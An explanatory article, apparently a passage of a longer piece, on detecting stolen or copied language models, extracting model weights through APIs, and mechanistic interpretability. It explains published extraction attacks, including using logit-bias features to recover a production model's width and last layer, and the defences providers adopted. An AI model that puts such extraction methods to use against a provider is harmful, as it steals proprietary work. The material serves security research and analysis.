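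Shuffling the units defeats this test, so Zhu and colleagues developed a second one. In most current language models, each hidden unit calculates two numbers from separate sets of weights and multiplies them together. A thief who shuffles the units must reorder both sets in the same way to keep the model working. The second test matches the units of one model to those of the other twice, once by the first number and once by the second. If the two matchings agree, the models are related, whatever order the units are in.

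This test still worked after the researchers replaced individual layers with wider ones trained from scratch. It also showed which layers Meta had kept when it cut Llama 3.1-8B down to make Llama 3.2-3B. The test has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but none of the 141 unrelated pairs produced a result like those of the related pairs.

Neither test can show which of two related models was derived from the other, or whether both were derived from a third. Both tests require the weights of both models, so an outsider can't use them on a closed model. They also treat a distilled student as independent of its teacher, because the student started from its own random weights.

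### Recognising a model by its answers

A suspected copy may be recognisable from its answers even when its weights are secret. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five models, including ChatGPT and Claude, and trained a program to identify which model wrote each answer. It was right 97.1% of the time on answers it hadn't seen, against 20% for guessing.

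The models can be identified largely by their choice of words, since shuffling the words in each answer made little difference to the program's accuracy. Accuracy also stayed above 90% when the answers were paraphrased or translated. Closely related models were harder to tell apart. With four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the program was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

This method is better at telling known models apart than at proving copying. The program has to choose one of the five models it was trained on, so it would attribute a sixth model's answer to one of them. Fine-tuning also changes a model's style. Sun and colleagues could tell a Qwen model from its fine-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy, so a thief who fine-tunes a copy may make it hard to recognise. A model can also pick up another model's style from its training data. This helps in spotting distillation,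 but it could also lead to accusations against an innocent developer whose training data included some of the large amount of ChatGPT text on the internet.

A more exact method uses the probabilities that a model calculates for every possible next token. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) bases this method on two steps at the end of nearly every language model. The model first rescales its intermediate results to a fixed length, which puts them on the surface of a sphere. It then multiplies them by its final weights, which stretches the sphere into the equivalent of an ellipse in thousands of dimensions, with a shape that depends on those weights.

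Suppose the intermediate result consists of two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8. Their squares add up to 1, so the point is on a circle of radius 1. A model whose final weights are 3 and 2 turns them into 1.8 and 1.6. Someone who knows these weights can divide by them and check that the squares add up to 1 again:

(1.8 ÷ 3)² + (1.6 ÷ 2)² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1

For a model with final weights of 3 and 1, the same check gives 0.36 + 2.56 = 2.92, so that model can't have produced the output.

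In tests with four open-weight models, the model that had produced an output always fitted it better than the others did, by several orders of magnitude. The method could even distinguish the final version of one model from a version saved shortly before. It needs only one token's worth of probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that forging the signature of a 70-billion-parameter model from outside would cost over $16 million in requests and then take their program thousands of years to calculate, though they warn against taking the time estimate too seriously.

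But a thief doesn't need to forge a signature. Fine-tuning erases the original one, because changing the weights changes the ellipse. The owner also needs to see the probabilities, and in 2025 OpenAI was the only major company that offered them, for a handful of models. The method is more useful for settling whether a particular company's model produced a disputed output than for catching someone who wants to hide a copy.

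If a suspect model's weights aren't public, a secret phrase that the owner trained into the original model before the theft is more suitable for checking it than the weight tests are. Zhu and colleagues note that someone who knows the phrase can test a suspect model just by sending it a request, and that this can also work on fine-tuned versions.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is another sign that two models share an origin. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often said owls. The preference passed to the student only when both had started as the same model.

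Skills can pass this way as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had learned to count letters in words, and the student trained on its answers to ordinary, unrelated instructions. In one version of the experiment, a student built on the teacher's base model reached 59.8% accuracy, more than double the base model's score. A student built on NVIDIA's Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5%, about the same as without the teacher, although it could learn to count letters when trained directly on that task.

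*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's intermediate results in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can reproduce those numbers by making the same shift, which also gives it the love of owls. In a model with different weights, the same shift affects the numbers differently.

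Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, linked it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and usually when they changed the standing instructions that precede each conversation.

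Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, attribute part of this to how Nief and colleagues chose their training settings. When the speed of learning was tuned separately for each setup, the smallest LoRA student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights fine-tuned. More data could make the effect appear in larger setups too. So the effect doesn't depend on LoRA, but it depends heavily on how the student is trained.

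The other dispute is whether teacher and student need a common origin. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small language models. They first had to retrain two of them, because they discovered that some publicly released models that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones. They then counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group did.

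| What teacher and student shared | Students above the whole comparison group | Typical (median) increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A common origin is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. Tang and colleagues got some of their strongest results between different models only after training so long that the students' general language ability suffered.

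An owner could in principle use this to test a suspect model. They would generate numbers with an owl-loving version of their own model, fine-tune the suspect on those numbers through its developer's service, and ask it for its favourite animal. A strong preference for owls would suggest a common origin. A weak preference would prove little, since it can also appear when the models are unrelated, and no preference could just mean that the service uses the wrong kind of fine-tuning. Someone who has the suspect's weights would do better to compare them directly with the owner's.

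### Three disputes about origin

In the best-known disputes so far, people have relied more on slips and odd coincidences than on these methods. In May 2024, three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that could answer questions about images, and said they had trained it for under $500. Other users noticed that its code and structure closely matched MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest.

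The Chinese team had taught its model to read ancient characters on bamboo strips, using images it had scanned itself and never published. Llama3-V could read them too, and made the same mistakes. This was convincing evidence of copying because the skill was so unusual. Many models can write a good poem or solve an equation, but no one else had a reason to teach a model these characters, or the data. The two students apologised and withdrew the model.

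The evidence in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu was statistical and much less conclusive. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Pangu Pro was derived from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. The group measured how widely certain weights vary in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns across layers. Huawei denied building on another company's model, though it acknowledged using some open-source code. Critics replied that the measure also gave high correlations for models nobody thought were related.

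This objection is serious because models with similar designs might show similar patterns for ordinary technical reasons, so 0.927 means little unless we know what unrelated models usually score. Zhu and colleagues' first test avoids this problem, because shuffling the units shows what chance alone would produce. Huawei published Pangu's weights, so outsiders could try the second test, which works on models with different architectures. Huawei could also let an auditor rerun part of the training, if it kept good enough records.

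In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2 without mentioning that it was based on Kimi K2.5. A user found a model name containing "kimi" in the service's traffic, and Cursor then confirmed the connection. A Cursor employee said that about three quarters of the computing power used to train the final model had gone into Cursor's own training. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, said that the use was authorised through a company that hosts its models. Composer 2's weights aren't public, so outsiders couldn't have compared them with Kimi's, and they might not have found out if Cursor hadn't left the name in the traffic.

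In all three cases, the alleged original was an open-weight model that anyone could download. The disputes were about credit, honesty and licences rather than stolen weights. A thief would have more reason than these developers to hide evidence of copying.

### What an owner can do with these methods

Whether an owner can recognise a copy depends on what the thief has done to it and what the owner can see.

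| What the other party did | Comparing weights | Writing habits | Signature in the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran an exact copy | Works | Probably works | Works |
| Shuffled the hidden units | Works with the second test | Probably works | Works |
| Fine-tuned the copy | Works | Uncertain | Fails |
| Trained a new model on its answers | Fails | May suggest a connection | Fails |

Comparing the weights is the best method, but it is possible mainly when the other party publishes them or a court or regulator can demand them. It would work well against someone who posts a stolen model online under a new name, but not against a government that uses one in secret.

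A thief can also use the stolen copy as a teacher, training a new model from random weights to match its full output probabilities. The new model would pass as independent in a weight test. The thief would have to pay for a substantial training run and would probably lose some of the original's ability, which gives the owner a little protection. But a thief who only wants to use the model in secret doesn't need to train a new one.

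A match doesn't show how the other party got the weights. Composer 2 would match Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot says that use was authorised. Two companies' models could also match because both started from the same open-weight model. An owner who trained from scratch can rule that out, and can use dated files or a repeatable training run to show that its model came first.

Opacity hardly hinders recognising a copy. Zhu and colleagues can show that two models are related without knowing what any unit does. Opacity may even help the owner slightly. Someone who steals readable source code can understand it and write a new program that does the same job, but a thief who can't explain the weights can't rewrite them by hand. They have to train again to get weights that look independent.

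## How much of the weights can be worked out from outside

Parameter extraction means calculating a model's weights from its answers. Complete extraction would reproduce the original model without a break-in, whereas training a student model on the answers produces a different model. Researchers have extracted the weights of small networks and of one layer of some commercial language models, but no one has published a method that works on a whole language model.

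### Three goals an attacker can have

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals for an attacker copying a model. Accuracy means the copy gives the right answers. Fidelity means it gives the same answers as the original, even when the original is wrong. Functional equivalence is stricter and requires the two models to agree on every possible input, even those no customer would send.

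Suppose the original model mistakes a husky in a photograph for a wolf. A thief who wants a good product would like the extracted model to answer "husky", but one who wants to find inputs that also fool the original would prefer "wolf".

The imitation of the two-input network in the first section achieved accuracy and fidelity on all four ordinary inputs but was not functionally equivalent to the original. An attacker who sees only a model's answers cannot be sure of recovering the identical file, because many different sets of weights compute the same function, though any of those sets would be just as useful to a thief.

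A model trained on the original's answers can come close to its accuracy. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues started with a model that recognised digits in photographs with 97.4% accuracy. They trained a second model using the first model's labels for only 250 images, plus many unlabelled images, and it reached 95.8%.

Fidelity was harder to achieve. In a test with pictures of clothing, the attacker had the same images, training settings and random choices used to train the original model, so only rounding differed. The two models still agreed on only 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of images made of random noise. Software that fixes the order of additions might have removed this difference, but a real attacker wouldn't have the training data and settings. Anyone who wants functional equivalence therefore needs to calculate the weights directly.

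### Solving for the weights of simple models

For the simplest models, this takes only school algebra. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds a bias, and turns the sum into a probability. With one input x, weight w and bias b:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(wx + b)), which we can rearrange as ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = wx + b

Suppose the service answers 27% for x = 0 and 73% for x = 1. The log-odds, wx + b, are then about −1 and 1, so b = −1 and w = 2. A model with 100 inputs has 101 unknowns, and 101 answers are normally enough to find them.

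Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method on Amazon's machine-learning service. They extracted one model with 650 requests in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 requests in about two and a half minutes. On another service, BigML, they used a different method and up to 4,013 requests to extract decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. They had trained all these models themselves as stand-ins for a victim's. When a service gave only its answer and no probability, they needed up to 100 times as many requests.

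### Finding the bends in a small network

A neural network's weights are harder to work out because its units switch on and off. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes a way to use this switching to find the weights. The method works on networks whose units compute max(0, z). The output of such a network changes at a constant rate until a unit switches, and the graph bends at that point.

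We can see this in the two-input network, h1 = max(0, x + y), h2 = max(0, x + y − 1), output = h1 − 2·h2. Hold y at 0 and increase x:

| x | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | x | 1 |
| Above 1 | 2 − x | −1 |

The graph bends at x = 0, where the slope rises by 1, and at x = 1, where the slope falls by 2. Each change in slope equals a unit's input weight times its output weight, here 1 × 1 and 1 × (−2). The positions of the bends give the biases, 0 and −1. Varying y instead of x gives the same two bends, so each unit gives both inputs the same weight.

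A bend doesn't show which side of it the unit is active on. A unit that computed max(0, −x − y) would produce the same bend at 0. In this network, the flat stretch below 0 rules out the other possibilities, because reversing the direction of either unit, or both, would give that stretch a slope. But two units have four possible combinations of directions, and the number doubles with each additional unit, which limited the 2020 method to shallow networks.

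After working out one layer, the attacker can allow for its effect and look for the bends the next layer produces. Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with 100,480 parameters that recognised handwritten digits. They used about 3 million requests, or 30 per parameter, and less than an hour of computing. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. For a deeper network of 4,020 parameters, they needed about 370,000 requests.

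### The largest networks recovered since

The largest figure, about 1.2 million parameters, comes from *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), which describes a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. But according to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), that experiment assumed the attacker already knew the size of every weight and had to find only whether it was positive or negative. Liu and colleagues add that the existing method for finding the sizes failed beyond the third layer.

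Their own method recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each, using nothing but the networks' answers. On 73% of the input space, the relative error was at most 0.036%. The largest of these networks takes 3,072 inputs, so we can count its parameters:

First layer: 3,072 × 8 weights + 8 biases = 24,584

Seven more hidden layers: 7 × (8 × 8 + 8) = 504

Output: 8 + 1 = 9

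The advance was in the network's depth rather than its size. The total is 25,097, a quarter of the 2020 figure, and 98% of it is in the first layer.

Attackers have also learned to extract networks using less information. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) extracted trained networks with up to six hidden layers of 16 units by seeing only the label each network chose, such as "7", without any scores. The extracted networks chose the same label as the originals more than 98% of the time, although the test inputs were random numbers rather than pictures of digits or clothes.

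### The last layer of a language model

Language models don't bend in this way, but their last layer has a different weakness. A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector. It multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In the largest version of Meta's first LLaMA model, it has 8,192 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The scores therefore can't all vary independently. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this to find the length of the hidden vector, which is called the model's width.

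Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and a hidden vector of two numbers. Its last layer has two weights for each word, and a word's score is its first weight times the first hidden number plus its second weight times the second. The hidden vectors for three prompts are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5).

| Word | Weights | Score, prompt A | Score, prompt B | Score, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
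| red | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| blue | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| green | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| black | 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| white | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

An attacker who sees only the scores can notice that every score for C is twice the score for A plus the score for B. The score for black, for example, is 2 × 4 + 7 = 15. This happens because any pair of hidden numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1), so any further list of scores must be the same combination of lists A and B. Any three lists are therefore linearly dependent, meaning that at least one is a combination of the others. Because A and B are not multiples of each other, the attacker can conclude that the width is two.

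With a real model, the attacker collects lists until further ones add nothing new. The number of independent lists is the model's width. Because of rounding, no list is an exact combination of the others, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop in how much each additional direction contributed. For the largest LLaMA model, this gave a width of 8,192, correct to within two.

The lists also reveal most of the last layer. Columns A and B give each word a pair of numbers, such as (1, 3) for red and (3, 4) for green. These pairs are the true weights in different coordinates, like the positions of towns on a map that someone has rotated and stretched. The change preserves relationships between the words. For example, green's weights are the sum of red's and blue's, both in the model and in the table. Carlini and colleagues proved that for a standard transformer, no one can recover the original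 coordinates from the answers alone.

### What the attack cost and how providers responded

OpenAI's API showed the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could combine these features to work out the scores of all the other tokens. They tried this on five models with OpenAI's permission.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
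|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Another team found the same weakness independently. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) estimates that gpt-3.5-turbo has a width of about 4,096, based on requests costing under $1,000.

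After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. A provider can stop customers from adjusting token scores, but some customers use that feature to control what the model writes. If customers can't adjust scores and see probabilities in the same request, the attack becomes about ten times more expensive. Hiding the probabilities isn't enough by itself, because the researchers could still recover each score with about four requests by adjusting scores and watching which token the model chose. A provider can also add random numbers to the hidden vector to make the model look wider than it is.

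By 2025 hardly any major company still offered probabilities, so the prices in the table are a poor guide to what the attack would cost against a newer model.

### How much of the model this leaves

The last layer is a small part of a large model. For the LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters:

Weights in the last layer: 32,000 × 8,192 ≈ 262 million

Share of the model: 262 million ÷ 65 billion ≈ 0.4%

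Even that 0.4% is known only up to a change of coordinates, which consists of 8,192 × 8,192, or about 67 million, unknown numbers. Knowing the width helps a competitor guess the model's total size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer itself and no obvious way to reach the next one. Their algebra works because only a multiplication separates the hidden vector from the scores, while the earlier layers include other kinds of steps.

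The method of finding bends requires an attacker who knows the architecture, can feed in any numbers, and gets answers calculated to 64 bits. Customers of a language model can't feed in arbitrary numbers, only tokens. Most such models use smooth curves in place of max(0, z), so they have no sharp bends to find. They also round numbers more coarsely, which can erase the small differences that reveal a slope. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) cites 16-bit arithmetic as one reason these attacks don't apply to the larger image networks it examines.

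Shi and Fu made progress on smooth curves in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). They took single blocks out of the open-weight models Qwen, Llama and Gemma and sent numbers directly into them. With high-precision arithmetic, the recovered blocks had a typical error below 1%. At lower precisions, the typical error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no recovered block matched every stored weight. But a customer can't send numbers directly into a block in the middle of a model or see what comes out of it. Shi and Fu write that working out a block's responses from the model's final output "remains unsolved".

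Even a perfect method would need a great many answers. Kimi K3's weights take up about 11.2 trillion bits. One token from a vocabulary of 160,000 can convey at most about 17.3 bits, so if the weights can't be compressed much, and the service returns only text:

11.2 trillion bits ÷ 17.3 bits per token ≈ 650 billion tokens

At $25 per million tokens, that many tokens would cost about $16 million. It is about 50 times the text in MiniMax's reported 13 million exchanges with Claude, assuming 1,000 tokens each. Real answers are far more predictable than this calculation assumes, so the number needed would be much higher. A thief who wanted only an approximate copy might need fewer.

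### Whether full extraction is impossible

None of this proves that extracting a whole language model is impossible. The existing proofs that extraction can be hard cover only particular kinds of network or particular methods.

Jagielski and colleagues showed that one can build a small network that outputs 0 for all but a tiny fraction of inputs. An attacker has to find that fraction by trial and error. For a network with 30 hidden units and inputs that can each take 256 values, this could require around 256^10, or 10^24, requests. At a million requests a second, that would take about 38 billion years. The proof shows that no method can extract every network efficiently, but not that a network trained on ordinary data has such hidden behavior. A secret phrase that the owner trained into a model might be just as hard to find, however.

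They also cite a proof that certain common training methods need exponentially more examples as depth increases to imitate networks with random weights. Trained networks don't have random weights, and the proof doesn't cover methods that look for individual bends. Another of their proofs shows that checking whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, even with both sets of weights, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. A thief may therefore be unable to confirm that an extraction is perfect, but could still use the result.

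The main evidence that outsiders can't recover all of a commercial language model's weights is that nobody has published a way to do it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, call complete recovery "impractical for billion-parameter models", which describes current methods rather than a proven limit. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), by the same group, reports that theory can't yet determine how much of a model an attacker could extract under different restrictions.

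In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov gave a reason to expect further attacks. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that keep their keys secret from someone who can choose the inputs, and nobody designs neural networks to protect their weights in this way. This is a good reason not to rely on the weights being hard to recover, but a system can be hard to solve even if nobody designed it to be. Since then, the complete recoveries described here have not exceeded roughly 100,000 parameters, and Kimi K3 has 28 million times as many.

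Theoretical research is slowly shifting in attackers' favour. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) examines how to recover the weights of attention, one of the parts that earlier methods couldn't handle. Its setting is simplified, and the work has no immediate practical implications.

The result most likely to change this assessment would be the recovery of two consecutive layers of an open-weight language model using only ordinary text inputs and what a commercial API returns. Anyone could check the result against the published weights. If the method worked at 16-bit precision, full extraction would become mainly a question of cost, and companies would have to limit how many queries any group of customers could make. A proof that extracting typical trained transformers is as hard as breaking a well-tested cipher would instead give companies a reason to rely on the difficulty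 of extraction, which for now rests on the lack of a known method.

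## Whether anyone holding the weights can explain how the model works

Someone who has a model's weights can read every number in the file but still has to work out what the numbers do. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms people can understand. It has worked well for a few small networks and for parts of some large ones.

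### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known success is a small transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. Given 60 and 70, for example, it outputs 130 − 113 = 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the remaining pairs right, so it had learned a general method that nobody had given it.

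The researchers found that the network places each number at an angle on a circle. Its first weights turn the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The middle of the network then combines the two numbers as in school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

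The last weights use these two values to calculate cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c. The cosine is 1 for the correct answer, because a + b − c is then 0 or 113, which makes the angle a whole number of turns.

A single wave can't reliably separate the correct answer from wrong ones. For 60 + 70 with k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct 17. The network therefore adds the scores from five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With the waves weighted equally, three of the possible answers score as follows.

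| k | Answer 17 (correct) | Answer 18 | Answer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues first noticed the waves as regular patterns in the weights and intermediate results. They then checked that the weights producing the final scores consisted almost entirely of the five waves, with under 0.55% left over. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a formula using a single wave.

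They also altered the network to see whether it depended on the waves. Removing any of the five from the output made the answers much worse, while removing other waves did no harm. Keeping only the five cut the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by 70%. When they replaced the outputs of the 433 units with the values their formulas gave, the loss rose by 3%, from a very low starting point, and the network got just as many answers right.

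Few trained networks have been explained this thoroughly. The explanation took a lot of manual work, though, and the formulas still don't fit 79 of the 512 units well.

### Disagreements about the same sum

Other networks may add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks to add with 59 instead of 113. They concluded that some used the method just described, which they called the Clock, and others used a different one, which they called the Pizza.

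The Clock method adds the angles of two numbers on a clock face. For 10 and 3, the angles are 300° and 90°, which add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. The pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1 o'clock, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the line nearest the midpoint gives the answer.

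The Pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't be used to distinguish the first answer, 8, from the second, 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

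The method a network learned seemed to depend on details of its design, such as its width. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these for later study.

Two later papers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both follow the same general plan, in which each group of units narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the groups together single out one. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, one of each kind. They found that both add the two points on the circle, as in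 the Pizza method, and concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the networks use waves, but they disagree about how the middle layers combine them. These networks are tiny compared with a commercial language model, and they do only one arithmetic task. Researchers seem unlikely to settle similar questions quickly for a model with trillions of weights.

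A study of multiplication gives more reason for hope. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division seemed to use every possible wave, which suggested a much messier method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had analysed the networks with the wrong mathematical tool. If the divisor is a prime number such as 7, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of some power of 3. The remainder of 3² is 2, and the remainder of 3³ is 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 12. Once the analysis arranges the numbers by exponent, only a few waves remain, and the network turns out to be adding exponents. Some of the apparent disorder in language models may also disappear when someone finds the right way to describe it, but we can't tell in advance how much.

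### Why single units explain so little

The addition network performs a single task, and most of its units have only one function. In a large model, many units respond to several unrelated concepts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call these units polysemantic and say they arise because the model has more concepts to represent than it has units.

Suppose a layer has only two units but has to keep track of three concepts: cats, France and poetry. It can represent each concept by a combination of the two units' outputs:

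cats = (1, 0)

France = (−0.5, 0.87)

poetry = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit's output changes with all three concepts, so nobody could give it a sensible label. This arrangement, which researchers call superposition, still works if the concepts rarely occur together.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo the superposition. It has one unit, called a feature, for each concept. In this example, each feature multiplies the layer's two outputs by its concept's pair of numbers, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with 0. For a text about cats, the layer's output is (1, 0), and the three features give 1, 0 and 0. For a text about cats in France, the output is the sum of the two concepts' pairs, (0.5, 0.87). The features give about 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the autoencoder finds the right two concepts but at half strength.

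With a real model, nobody knows the concepts or their directions beforehand. Researchers run the model on a lot of text and record a layer's outputs. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each output from a set of features, with a penalty for using many at once. They label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, and can test the label by increasing or suppressing the feature while the model runs.

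*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reports that researchers had used this method on models with billions of weights by the middle of 2024. The review also describes problems with the method, including that some features never activate, some duplicate others, and retraining the autoencoder with a different seed can produce different features. The last problem is serious because it suggests the features may not be the model's real parts.

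### Tracing one answer through Claude

A list of features shows which concepts are present but not how the model gets from one to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to study these steps. They train a set of features, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's blocks of ordinary units. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of several later ones. The replacement model is the original model with these features in place of those blocks.

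To study one answer, the researchers run the original model on a prompt and record which features are active. They keep the attention pattern from that run, which determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. Wherever the features fail to reproduce what the original blocks calculated, they add a correction called an error node. They can then calculate one feature's influence on another by simple multiplication.

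Suppose a feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 0.3 to a later feature, so it contributes 0.6. If a second feature contributes 0.3 and an error node contributes 0.1, the later feature's total is 1.0, and the 10% from the error node is unexplained. Repeating this for every active feature gives an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what in producing the answer. The researchers then remove the weak connections, group similar features, and change some of the features in the original model to see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

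In one example, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it" and had it write a second line to rhyme. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the first word of the new line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the new line ended in "habit". Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that, although the model writes one token at a time, it chose the final word first and wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it.

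The researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method. The error nodes make up the difference, but nobody can say what they represent. Because the method keeps the attention pattern fixed, it doesn't explain why the model drew on one earlier word and not another. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so someone who wants to know how the model will respond to another may have to start again.

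The graph may also show the wrong steps. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model might first work out "Texas" and then "Austin". A transcoder could reproduce the answer by connecting "Dallas" directly to "Austin", skipping "Texas". *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, found shortcuts like this in a small model whose true workings were known. Transcoder training can encourage these shortcuts because it usually penalizes using many features, and a shortcut needs fewer. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary.

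### When several explanations fit

Two people can explain even a tiny network differently and both seem right. For the two-input network from the first section, one explanation is that h1 counts how many inputs are 1, h2 detects when both are, and the output is the count minus twice h2. Another is that h1 means "at least one", h2 means "both", and the output means "at least one but not both". Both accounts fit all four inputs, but we can test them by disconnecting h2. The output is then 1 when one input is 1 and 2 when both are, which only the first account predicts.

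In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on the same two-input task, then listed every circuit, or part of the network that could do the task alone.

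Researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit's units could be read as logical steps such as "and" and "or" in 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 readings. The researchers also started with two possible algorithms and looked for units that matched their steps. They found another 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

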